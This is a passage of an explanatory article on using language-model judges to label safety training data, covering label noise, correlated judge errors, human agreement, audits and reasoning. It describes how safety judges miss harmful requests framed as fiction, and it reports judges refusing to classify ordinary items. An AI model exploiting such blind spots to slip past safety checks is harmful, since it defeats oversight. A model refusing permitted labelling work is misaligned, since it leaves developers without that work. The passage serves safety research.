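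The damage depends on what the student can distinguish. If it could not tell a fictional request from a plain one, it would treat all unsafe requests as one large group, 90% of them correctly labelled, and would flag them all. A more capable student can recognise narrower kinds of item, so it may also learn the judge's mistakes on them. A judge's errors can act as random noise even if it gives the same verdict every time it sees an item, as long as the errors are unrelated to anything the student can detect.

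Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, let the flip rate τ(x) vary with the item x. They assume that it depends only on the item's content, not on its true label. The correct decision boundary stays the same if τ(x) is below one half for every item, so the judge's error rate in its worst category matters more than its average error rate. With enough data, a student would still learn to flag fictional requests if judge B missed 45 of every 100, but would learn to let them through if it missed 55.

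The student can still learn when the flip rate is just below one half, but the guarantee on its error is much weaker. Menon and colleagues bound the student's excess error, or how far it falls short of the best possible classifier. Its excess error on the true labels is at most its excess error on the judge's labels multiplied by 1/(1 − 2τ), where τ is the highest flip rate of any item. The multiplier is 1.25 when τ is 10% and 10 when τ is 45%.

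Their guarantee also covers only a cut-off of 50%. Developers of guard models may prefer a lower one, because a missed threat can do more harm than a false alarm. To flag every item whose probability of being unsafe is at least t, they would have to apply a cut-off of t + τ(x)(1 − 2t) to the probability the student learned from the noisy labels, where τ(x) is the item's flip rate. With t = 0.2, that cut-off is 0.26 for items with a flip rate of 10% and 0.44 for items with a flip rate of 40%. No single cut-off suits both, and developers would need to know the judge's error rate on each kind of item to set the right ones. Menon and colleagues also found no equivalent guarantee for F1, a common score for guard models.

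Where the most common label is wrong, better training methods do not help much. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, compare how strongly the noisy labels and the true labels favour the right answer for each item. With two possible labels this relative signal strength is

(η̃ − ½) / (η − ½), or 0 if this is negative

Let ε be the share of items on which the signal is zero or very weak. No method that learns only from the noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below about ε/2, plus a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. Guessing at random on those items would achieve ε/2, but the training data doesn't mark which items they are. Ordinary training, which ignores the noise, has an excess error of at most about ε, plus a term that also shrinks with more examples. For judge B, ε is 1%, the share of conversations that present a harmful request as fiction. Having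 the same judge label ten times as many conversations would reduce only the shrinking term.

Since ordinary training comes close to the theoretical limit, special methods for noisy labels have little room to improve on it in the worst case. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) reached a similar conclusion. Zhu and colleagues also got the best results reported at the time on a benchmark of noisy image labels by using ordinary training on features that another model had learned without labels.

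### What a panel of judges can fix

A developer can have several judges label each item and take the majority verdict. The argument for this goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every voter is right more often than wrong and they vote independently, the majority verdict of a larger jury is more often right.

Take three judges that each mislabel 10% of items. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err, which can happen in three ways, or when all three do:

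3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%

Now suppose half of each judge's error comes from items that mislead all three. These items make up 5% of the total, and the vote on them is always wrong. Each judge makes its other errors, also 5% of the total, on the remaining 95% of items, so its error rate there is 0.05/0.95 = 5.26%. If these other errors are independent, the majority's error rate is

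0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.0526² × 0.9474 + 0.0526³) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0080 ≈ 5.8%

If the judges share all their errors, they always vote alike, and the majority is wrong on 10% of items. The same calculation for nine judges gives the last column of this table:

| Errors | One judge | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 2.8% | 0.09% |
| Half shared | 10% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
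| All shared | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Adding judges to a panel removes the errors they make separately but not the ones they share. A student with plenty of data would average out many of the separate errors anyway, as judge A's student did, so a panel can make the labels look much cleaner without making the student much better.

A formula from survey statistics expresses the loss as a number of effective votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

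effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

In the half-shared case φ is 0.47, so nine judges count as 1.9 independent votes, and adding more judges can never raise that above 1/φ, or 2.1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine real language models and also got about two.

### What agreement among judges can show

Like repeated runs of a single judge, a panel does not reveal a mistake that all its members make. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that vote entropy, a measure of disagreement that is highest when a panel splits evenly, is zero both when all the judges are right and when all are wrong.

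More elaborate methods estimate how reliable each judge is. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates in patient records when nobody knows the true answers. The method estimates the true labels from the votes and uses them to estimate each observer's error rates. It then re-estimates the labels, giving reliable observers more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

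The method relies on one key assumption, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) states formally. Once the true label is fixed, the observers' answers v₁, v₂ and v₃ are independent:

P(v₁, v₂, v₃ | true label) = P(v₁ | true label) × P(v₂ | true label) × P(v₃ | true label)

Dawid and Skene did not establish when the method finds the right error rates. Later researchers proved that these rates can be found under certain conditions, according to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021).

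The simplest version gives each judge a single error rate, which makes it equivalent to Angluin and Laird's random noise, as *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) notes. Two judges with error rates e₁ and e₂ agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

A₁₂ = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂, which gives 2A₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

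Write c₁₂ for 2A₁₂ − 1, and likewise for the other pairs. Three judges give three equations with three unknowns, and the solution for the first judge is

(1 − 2e₁)² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

If three independent judges each have a 10% error rate, any two of them agree on 82% of items. Each c is then 0.64, so 1 − 2e₁ is 0.8 and the estimated error rate is 10%, which is correct. This estimate requires no gold labels, but it does assume that the judges are right more often than wrong, because an error rate of 90% would fit the votes equally well.

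If the judges share errors, the same formula gives wrong answers:

| Errors | Agreement between two judges | Estimated error rate | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 82% | 10% | 10% |
| Half shared | 90.5% | 5.0% | 10% |
| All shared | 100% | 0% | 10% |

The estimate leaves out almost exactly the errors the judges share, because the formula treats every agreement as evidence of accuracy. The result is even worse if only two of the three judges share their errors. Suppose those two make identical mistakes, the third errs independently, and each has a true error rate of 10%. The formula then estimates error rates of 0% for the first two and 18% for the third. The only judge that could reveal the others' mistakes gets the highest estimated error rate, and a vote weighted by these estimates would ignore it.

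Torrance (1994) found the same pattern in related methods for evaluating medical tests. The methods overrated observers whose errors were dependent and underrated independent observers in the same group. They were most dangerous when the disease was rare and the false positive rate was high, as is common in screening. Moderation meets at least the first condition, because unsafe messages are rare.

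Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, drop the independence assumption altogether, since language models share training data and methods. They prove that the votes alone then cannot narrow down the share of items that are truly unsafe, which could be anywhere from 0% to 100% whatever the pattern of votes. This is because the votes might be unrelated to the truth, in which case safe and unsafe items would produce the same pattern. Assuming that unsafe items get at least as many "unsafe" votes as safe ones does not help, because the numbers could still be equal.

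Only evidence from outside the panel of models, such as expert labels, narrows the range of possible values for the true share of toxic responses. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 chatbot responses that experts had checked for toxicity, along with labels from three older models. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the responses. Measured against the expert labels, its recall was 79.5% and its false positive rate was 12.9%. The recall alone implies that at most 70.7% of the responses were toxic, and the false positive rate alone implies that at least 49.7% were. The actual share was 65.0%. The three models all missed the same 14.2% of the toxic responses, about three times as many as if their errors had been independent.

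The outside labels also need to come from the same kind of material the judge will label. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), which studies judges that assess AI agents on multi-step tasks, shows that a judge's error rates can depend on what it reads, so rates measured on one agent may be wrong for another. By the same reasoning, a judge's error rate on plain requests can't be assumed to hold for fictional ones.

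### When the student surpasses its judge

Judge A's student did better than its judge because random errors cancel out. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a weak model's labels could train a much stronger one, and called the effect weak-to-strong generalization. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), their GPT-4-level model, trained only on labels from a GPT-2-level model, recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between the two. Suppose the weak model scores 70% and the strong one would score 90% with correct labels. If the strong model scores 80% with the weak model's labels, it has recovered half the gap.

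In safety labelling, the judge is usually larger than the student, so the result does not carry over directly. In most theories of the effect, the student has some advantage over its teacher. It may be able to represent more complicated patterns, its training may penalise complicated solutions more heavily, or training may stop before the student has learned all the teacher's errors.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* examines whether a student can outperform its teacher without any of these advantages. In one of its settings, teacher and student both use linear regression and train the same way to convergence, but the student trains on too few newly labelled inputs to reproduce the teacher exactly. On this account, a limit on the student can protect it from the teacher's errors. This setting is closer to that of a small guard model, though linear regression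 is far simpler than a language model.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) finds that a student is more likely to surpass its teacher if it comes close to the teacher's average prediction. Suppose three versions of a judge give an unsafe item scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 would be correct. Their average squared error is 0.117. A student that learns the average score, 0.7, has a squared error of 0.090. It has removed the variance, the part of the error that differs between versions, and kept the bias, the part they have in common. If all three versions score a fictional request at 0.05, the error is all bias, and learning the average removes none of it.

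Xu and colleagues also show that, with a squared-error loss, making the student larger can ensure that it reaches the teacher's average. In their experiments, students did better when training included reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the label and the student's prediction in the usual loss. This loss is less sensitive to the teacher's uncertainty, so it may help with items like the tablet question, where the judge is uncertain, but probably not with a blind spot, where the judge shows no such uncertainty.

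The student's gain over its teacher can be large. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses simple two-layer networks and finds conditions under which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. Halving the teacher's error would then cut the student's to a quarter. Under other conditions the gain is smaller or absent. The outcome depends partly on when training stops.

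*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) also found that the length of training matters. In its setup, a simple student network of the kind used for images learns from an even simpler one. When data was plentiful, the student corrected wrong labels early in training, but further training could make it worse again. When data was scarce, the student fitted its training labels closely, and the number of examples determined whether this did harm.

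Judge B's student may have another advantage, because the limit that Zhu and colleagues proved applies to methods that learn only from the noisy labels, and a language model has already learned a great deal from other text. The student may treat instructions for a poison as similar whether or not a character in a story gives them. If so, training on the correct labels in the other nine categories makes it more likely to flag both versions, while training on the 100 wrong labels makes it more likely to let the fictional one through. Stopping training early might preserve the tendency to flag both. But if the developer measures progress against judge B's own labels, the score will rise as the student learns judge B's blind spot, so the developer needs gold labels for fictional requests to choose when to stop.

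## How well the labels match human judgement

In most studies that compare a judge's labels with people's, the two match on about 80% to 95% of items, which is often close to how well people match each other. A judge with agreement this high can still usually fail on a particular kind of item, and most of the samples are too small to show this if that kind is rare.

### Agreement with people and between people

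Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, had three annotators score 80 texts written by reasoning models, some chains of thought and some final answers. The annotators rated each text from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical risk) on 20 safety principles, such as privacy and physical harm. Two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, did the same. On the chains of thought, a judge and a person gave exactly the same score 84.7% of the time, compared with 80.9% for two people. On the final answers, the figures were 86.7% and 84.3%.

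Many of these matches were probably easy. A request for poison raises no copyright issue, so nearly everyone will give it a 1 on that principle. Kappa discounts much of this easy agreement. For whether a chain of thought scored at least 4, kappa was 0.71 between judge and person and 0.62 between people. For answers, the values were 0.74 and 0.68. Agreement was still higher between judge and person, but all the scores come from the same 80 texts, and another 80 might narrow or reverse the gap.

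A judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, even if its judgement is no better than theirs. Suppose 70% of raters would call an answer unsafe. Two raters picked at random agree on it 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a judge that always gives the majority label agrees with a random rater 70% of the time.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, studied a subtler harm, in which a chatbot encourages unhealthy attachment by flattering users or posing as a substitute for friends. Six raters labelled 90 responses, with two raters for each. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the raters in 86.7% of comparisons (kappa 0.71), and the raters agreed with each other on 88.9% of the responses (kappa 0.76). One pair of raters had a kappa of 0.93 and another had 0.63, though each pair labelled only 30 responses.

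These scores are for one judge, Claude, with one set of instructions, which the researchers had revised until its verdicts matched their own reading of each rule. In a second study of 180 responses, Claude's kappa with the raters was 0.65, compared with 0.73 between raters. GPT-5.4 reached only 0.44 with the same instructions. A developer who switches to another judge therefore needs to repeat the check, even if the new model is just as capable.

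### The same percentage with different errors

HateBench is a collection of 7,838 texts written by language models, which people have labelled as hateful or not. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini relabel the texts with reasoning switched on. It matched 86.4% of the human labels. It wrongly flagged 748 texts as hateful, about 18% of the non-hateful ones, and missed 270, about 8% of the hateful ones. On 900 newly generated texts, it matched 87.6% of the human labels, wrongly flagging 58 texts and missing 19. A guard model trained on these labels would probably block too many non-hateful texts.

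*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports almost the same agreement, 86.7%, between a judge and two safety experts on 270 chatbot responses. This time the judge missed 26 unsafe responses and raised 10 false alarms, so the researchers concluded that it understated the danger. But the misses outnumbered the false alarms partly because most of the sample was unsafe. The reported precision of 94.4% implies that about 195 of the 270 responses were unsafe, so the judge mislabelled about 13% of both the unsafe and the safe responses. At those rates, most of its errors in ordinary traffic would be false alarms, because most messages there are safe.

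Agreement can also be high when the judge separates the two classes poorly. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two mental-health experts labelled replies from chatbots acting as counsellors. The judge agreed with them on 77.9% to 86.8% of replies, depending on whose labels served as the standard, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39, while recall was above 91%. These figures suggest that most of the replies were harmful and that the judge was poor at recognising the harmless ones.

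The highest agreement comes from *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), where the majority vote of three models matched people on about 94% of responses. The check covered 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses in each language. With an even split, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is about 0.88. The task was fairly simple, because every refusal or incoherent answer counted as safe under the judges' prompt.

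### A good average with a failing class

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, sorted chatbot responses into six types of behaviour instead of two. "Safe help" means declining the dangerous part of a request and offering something useful instead. The judge, a small Llama model, saw only the response and not the request. One human rater then labelled 105 responses under the same conditions:

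| Human label | Responses | Judge gave the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 38 | 35 |
| Refusal | 21 | 18 |
| Clarification | 15 | 14 |
| Safe help | 27 | 5 |
| Source isolation (treating quoted text as data, not as instructions) | 4 | 0 |
| All | 105 | 72 |

Excluding safe-help responses, the judge matched 67 of 78 human labels (86%), a rate similar to that of the judges in the other studies. On safe-help responses it matched only 19%. That sample was small, but even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is only about 37%. The judge labelled 15 of the 22 safe-help responses it got wrong as compliance. The careful answer to the tablet question is an example of safe help, and a developer who used this judge to remove compliant answers to dangerous requests could delete the best examples in the training set.

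Because there was only one rater, some of these errors may be the rater's. Gupta and Tanwisuth re-examined the disagreements with an AI model's help. Seven of the 15 responses that the judge called compliance gave information without any visible refusal or limit, so the judge's label may have been right. Five clearly declined part of the request and offered an alternative, as the definition of safe help requires. The other three were hard to classify without the original request. All four source-isolation labels looked like mistakes by the rater.

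Huang and colleagues designed their second study to find such gaps, using 20 responses for each of nine rules. Claude agreed with the raters in 82.2% of all comparisons but only 70% of those about flattery, where the raters agreed with each other 90% of the time. Claude is apparently worse than people at judging whether a message deserves the praise it gets. In the HateBench study, the judge's F1 was 0.96 on texts about Christians and 0.75 on texts about Asian people. A student model trained on those labels would learn a less reliable rule for some groups than for others, and the overall score would not show the difference.

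Sometimes a judge mislabels a class of problems because it has no label for them. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a quality judge for a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. The judge could score only whether the chatbot understood the customer, kept to the brand's tone, and personalised the service. In its free-text notes, it described 114 problems with shopping carts or order confirmations, but it scored 113 of them as faults of tone. Some of these cases involved customers who mentioned an allergy just before confirming an order. A safety judge that has to choose between "hate speech" and "safe" could mislabel a threat in the same way, even if it describes the threat correctly in its rationale.

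### Comparing judges without human labels

Human labels are expensive, so some researchers compare judges only with each other. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges 356 answers from one chatbot, in English and translated into five other languages. Of these, 300 dealt with advice in regulated fields such as finance or with automated decisions such as hiring, and 56 dealt with violence and other obvious harms. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each answer, including whether it was safe and whether it contained warnings.

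Pairs of judges agreed on the safety of the advice 74% to 79% of the time, depending on the language. Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two labellers, was slightly below zero. The judges agreed mainly because most of them called nearly everything safe. They agreed on violence about 90% of the time, with an alpha between 0.42 and 0.61.

Measuring how often judges disagree can establish a minimum error rate but not a maximum, because judges can make the same mistakes. If every answer has one correct label, one of two judges who disagree must be wrong, so their error rates add up to at least their rate of disagreement. Pairs of judges disagreed on the safety of 26% of the English-language advice answers, so the average judge was wrong on at least 13%.

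Some of the disagreement may come from an ambiguous prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give advice in regulated fields. The other judges apparently treated such advice as acceptable. The judges were asked only whether the response was safe, so neither reading is clearly wrong. A written policy would settle whether such advice is allowed, and gold labels could then show which judges follow the policy.

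Judges that disagree about single items may still agree about averages. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found kappas of 0.47 to 0.66 between pairs of automated safety judges, but all the judges showed broadly the same trends over large samples. Huang and colleagues found that three judges ranked chatbots in nearly the same order but gave the same verdict on only 74% to 86% of individual responses. Agreement on averages is good enough for comparing chatbots, but a student model learns from the individual labels.

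### How firm the human standard is

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to the next. Having more people label each item averages out noise, such as a tired rater's slip, but doesn't remove differences in standards. If six raters in ten consider a joke harmless and four consider it hateful, the majority label is "safe" however many people the developer asks, and a judge that labels the joke unsafe is marked wrong. Storing the gold label as 0.4 unsafe would preserve the disagreement.

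Expertise matters most when a label depends on a fact. A pharmacist can tell whether an answer names a dangerous number of sleeping tablets, while a crowdworker may notice only that the tone is caring. For an insult or a threat, ordinary raters may do as well, and they cost less, so a developer can afford several per item. Experts also disagree with each other. The two safety experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had a kappa of 0.69, no higher than that of the raters in *EUDAIMONIA*, though the tasks differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of expertise.

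Whose label should count also depends on what the developer wants to measure. The people who wrote a company's policy have the final say on whether an item breaks it, and a crowdworker who reads the policy differently is mistaken. But the policy's writers have no such authority on whether users would feel demeaned.

Raters' cultural background also affects the human labels a judge is measured against. In OpenAI's experiment, some raters favoured answers with a US hotline number, which suits only users in the US. A judge trained to match those raters would have scored well on agreement with them while reproducing their assumption that users are in the US.

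*IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o with human annotators on South Asian material. Kappa was 0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.61 for gender and caste discrimination and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. It varied less by language, from 0.65 for Marathi to 0.69 for Hindi. The judge may lack local knowledge about caste, or the annotators themselves may disagree more about it. Comparing annotators with each other in each category would help distinguish these explanations. A developer whose product serves several countries can collect gold labels in each country and report agreement separately.

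### Whether human-level agreement is enough

Developers have long trained models on human labels. If a judge agrees with human labellers as well as they agree with each other, it seems reasonable to let it replace one of them, at a fraction of the cost. *Chain of Risk* (Li and colleagues) makes a version of this argument when it calls its two judges a reliable proxy for human safety judgements.

The weakness of the argument is that equal agreement does not mean equal errors. Suppose each human labeller mislabels 5% of items at random. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

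0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%

Now suppose a judge is right about everything except harmful requests presented as fiction, which make up 5% of the items and which it always calls safe. It agrees with a human labeller on 95% of the ordinary items and on 5% of the fictional requests:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%

The agreement is identical, but a student would copy only the judge's errors, as judge B's student did.

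Human errors are not purely random either, as the hotline example shows, and relying on a single human labeller would cause a similar problem. But a large team usually includes people with different habits and backgrounds, whereas one judge applies the same habits to every item. The argument from human-level agreement is therefore much stronger when the agreement holds within each category. *EUDAIMONIA* found human-level agreement overall in its first study, but agreement on flattery fell short of that level in its second.

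### What a random audit can rule out

A developer who can't check every label can audit a random sample. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors among n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit on the error rate of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 300 items without an error, the developer can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, because a 1% error rate would produce a sample with no errors only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

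The rule also applies to recall. In one batch of conversations, Zhang and colleagues found that the ordering chatbot's automatic quality check caught none of 23 defects that people had confirmed. By the rule, the check's recall on such defects is at most 3/23, or 13%.

A judge with an error rate below 1% can still consistently mislabel one kind of example. If that kind makes up 0.1% of the data, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of including none of it.

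| Blind spot's share of the data | Chance that 500 random items contain none of it | Items needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 61% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 30,000 |

If the judge consistently mislabeled one kind of example, and that kind made up 0.1% of a training set the size of DT-Guard's, about 800 examples would be labeled wrong. Finding one of them in an audit might not reveal the pattern, because a single error looks like an accident. The developer would need to find several and notice what they have in common.

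### Correcting the number of unsafe items

An audit also lets the developer correct the judge's count of unsafe items. The Rogan–Gladen correction comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in terms of recall and the false positive rate:

estimated share unsafe = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

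The judge in the worked example flags 13.5% of 10,000 conversations, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%:

(0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10

The correction recovers the true share, 10%, because the error rates used here are exactly right. If the developer moves the judge to traffic that is 3.4% unsafe, and the judge wrongly flags 7% of safe messages there instead of 5%, it will flag 9.8% of all messages. The formula with the old error rates will then estimate the unsafe share at 5.7%, well above the true 3.4%.

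Researchers often have to assume that error rates measured on a labelled sample also hold for the rest of the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, applied error rates from 164 labelled pairs of review comments to 65,704 pairs. None of the labelled pairs had two human-written comments, and the researchers describe it as plausible but untested that the rates hold for such pairs.

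*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's error rates can differ greatly between models. Two judges marked two models' answers to test questions. For one judge on biology, recall minus the false positive rate was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In a biology comparison, using one model's error rates to correct both models' results made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. A small difference between recall and the false positive rate also magnifies errors, because the correction formula divides by it. If the difference is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the share flagged moves the estimate by ten points. If the judge flags nothing, as with the ordering chatbot's quality check, the correction cannot recover the true rate.

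Prediction-powered inference needs no separate estimates of recall and false positives. It takes the share that the judge flags in the large set and subtracts the judge's average excess over human labels in a small random sample:

estimated share unsafe = share flagged in the large set − (share flagged in the sample − share unsafe in the sample according to people)

Suppose experts label 400 further conversations from the same traffic. They find 46 unsafe (11.5%), while the judge flags 60 (15%), which is 3.5 points too many. Subtracting this from the judge's 13.5% rate on the 10,000 conversations gives an estimate of 10%. The expert labels alone would have given 11.5%, because the sample happened to contain too many unsafe conversations. The judge also flagged an unusually high share of the sample, and the method uses this to correct the estimate.

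Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. For the worked example, with 400 expert labels, their formulas give these margins of error:

| Method | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±2.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±2.7 |
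| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight | ±2.0 |

The tuned version multiplies the judge's contribution by the weight that minimizes the variance, here 0.63. Without the judge, the developer would need about 860 expert labels instead of 400 to reach ±2.0 points.

Both methods correct the total number of unsafe items but not the individual labels. A developer can use them to find out that a training set contains more unsafe items than the judge flagged, but not which items those are, so the student still learns from the wrong labels.

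### Choosing which items to check

The developer can find more wrong labels by auditing items where errors are likely. In the worked example, the 8,650 conversations that the judge labelled safe include 100 unsafe ones, so checking 500 at random would find about six. If a second classifier, from a different model family, flagged 400 of the 8,650 as suspicious, and these included 60 of the 100 unsafe ones, checking all 400 would find ten times as many errors with less work.

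Developers can choose items by loofor disagreement between the judge and a second model, or by searching the judge's rationales. In Zhang and colleagues' latest set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected fault in 125, although the automatic check passed every one. A safety developer could likewise search for rationales that mention a danger but end in "safe".

A targeted sample overstates the error rate unless the developer weights the results. Suppose people check 200 of the 400 suspicious conversations and find 30 errors, then check 300 of the other 8,250 and find one. Each error in the suspicious group represents two errors, and the one in the larger group represents 27.5. The estimate is therefore 60 + 27.5, or about 88 missed conversations. If they had found two errors in the larger group, the estimate would have been 115. Most of the uncertainty comes from the larger group,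 so the developer still needs a random sample.

The second model may also share the judge's blind spot, in which case neither disagreement between them nor a suspicious rationale will reveal it. People can then test particular kinds of item directly. For judge B, ten harmful requests presented as fiction would be enough, because a judge that missed only 10% of such requests would miss all ten about once in ten billion tries.

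## Does step-by-step reasoning make the labels better?

On safety tests, letting a judge reason before its verdict has usually made it slightly more accurate, though some models became less accurate. Reasoning seems to help most when the written policy differs from what the model learned in training. It also makes the judge more confident when it is wrong, which makes bad labels harder to find.

### Early comparisons

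In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study first released in 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) had the language model PaLM 2 choose the safer of two chatbot answers and compared its choices with human preferences. To add reasoning, they had the model explain which answer was better, then put this explanation into the prompt and used the model's probabilities of "1" and "2" as the verdict. They ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because the order of the answers can sway a judge.

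The table shows the share of pairs on which the judge agreed with people. The detailed prompt gave fuller rating instructions, and the examples were pairs that already had a verdict.

| Prompt | No examples | One example | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 69.4% | 71.7% | 72.1% |
| Short, with reasoning | 70.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Detailed | 70.1% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 70.1% | 69.9% | 69.2% |

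Reasoning added 1.2 points to the short prompt and nothing to the detailed one. Each figure comes from 3,000 to 4,000 pairs and has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the 1.2-point gain may be partly chance. Including two examples without reasoning worked better than reasoning, and adding reasoning to the detailed prompt with two examples lowered the score by 2.4 points. When the same judge compared summaries of Reddit posts, reasoning added 1.4 points with the short prompt and 0.6 with the detailed one.

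A much larger gain appears in the baselines that Liu and colleagues ran for *GuardReasoner*. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4 the same safety tests with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and scored them by F1, here out of 100:

| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, reasoning | GPT-4 | GPT-4, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 70.0 | 78.0 | 76.6 | 76.9 |
| Harmful answers | 69.4 | 74.5 | 71.8 | 72.4 |
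| Refusals | 81.7 | 83.4 | 90.3 | 90.3 |

GPT-4o gained eight points on prompts and five on answers, while GPT-4's scores, which started higher on every task, barely changed. About 90% of GPT-4o's gain on prompts came from two of the six test sets, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set.

Some of that gain may come from fewer refusals to classify rather than better judgement. GPT-4o declined to classify an item in 36.8% of cases on average and GPT-4 in 24.8%, and the researchers counted each refusal as a verdict of "harmful". If the instruction to reason made GPT-4o decline less often, fewer harmless prompts would have counted as harmful, which would have raised its F1. The published refusal rates are not broken down by instruction. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons, scored only 69.4 on prompts, although the researchers tested it on a small sample because of the cost.

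### The same model in both modes

Some newer models can either reason or answer directly, which allows a cleaner comparison of the two modes. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three such models from the Qwen3 family, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and kept the prompt format and sampling settings the same. The judges chose the better of two answers on three public benchmarks. Reasoning helped most with mathematics and code. Gains on safety were limited, and some judges did worse on it when they reasoned.

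The researchers also read individual cases to find out why. Reasoning helped when a judge had something to verify, such as the steps of a calculation. It made little difference when the right choice was obvious on a first reading. It made judgments worse when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. With the tablet question, for example, a judge might start to focus on the grandmother's medical privacy instead of the overdose.

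The possible benefit shrank as the judges grew, because the larger ones were already more accurate without reasoning. Developers now label data with much larger models than these, so reasoning may add even less to their safety labels. But newer models have had more training in reasoning, which could increase the benefit.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how consistent judges were, with safety as one of five subjects. Without reasoning, judges generally became less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard comparisons, the weaker models became much less consistent, while some of the strongest stayed the same or improved slightly. Developers therefore have a stronger case for using reasoning when the judge is a weak model.

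The best evidence for reasoning comes from unusual policies. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien at NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter guard model to work both with and without reasoning. Half of its training examples included a rationale and half had only the label, and a marker at the start of the prompt selected the mode. On standard safety tests its F1 was 0.846 with reasoning and 0.847 without.

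On two tests with custom policies, the average F1 was 0.868 with reasoning and 0.855 without. The whole gain came from one test, where F1 rose from 0.832 to 0.865, while reasoning made the score slightly worse on the other. The policies in the test that improved can contradict ordinary safety rules, for example by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work. A hospital whose staff may ask about lethal doses would have a similar policy, and a judge that answers without reasoning might apply its usual idea of what is unsafe instead.

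Training on longer rationales did not improve results on the standard tests. Sreedhar and colleagues trained one guard model on rationales of about 300 tokens and another on single sentences of about 15 tokens, and both reached an F1 of 0.841. On the custom policies, the model trained on longer rationales scored higher, at 0.878 against 0.854. Both models were trained for the task, so a general-purpose judge may behave somewhat differently.

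### Confidence rises even when the verdict is wrong

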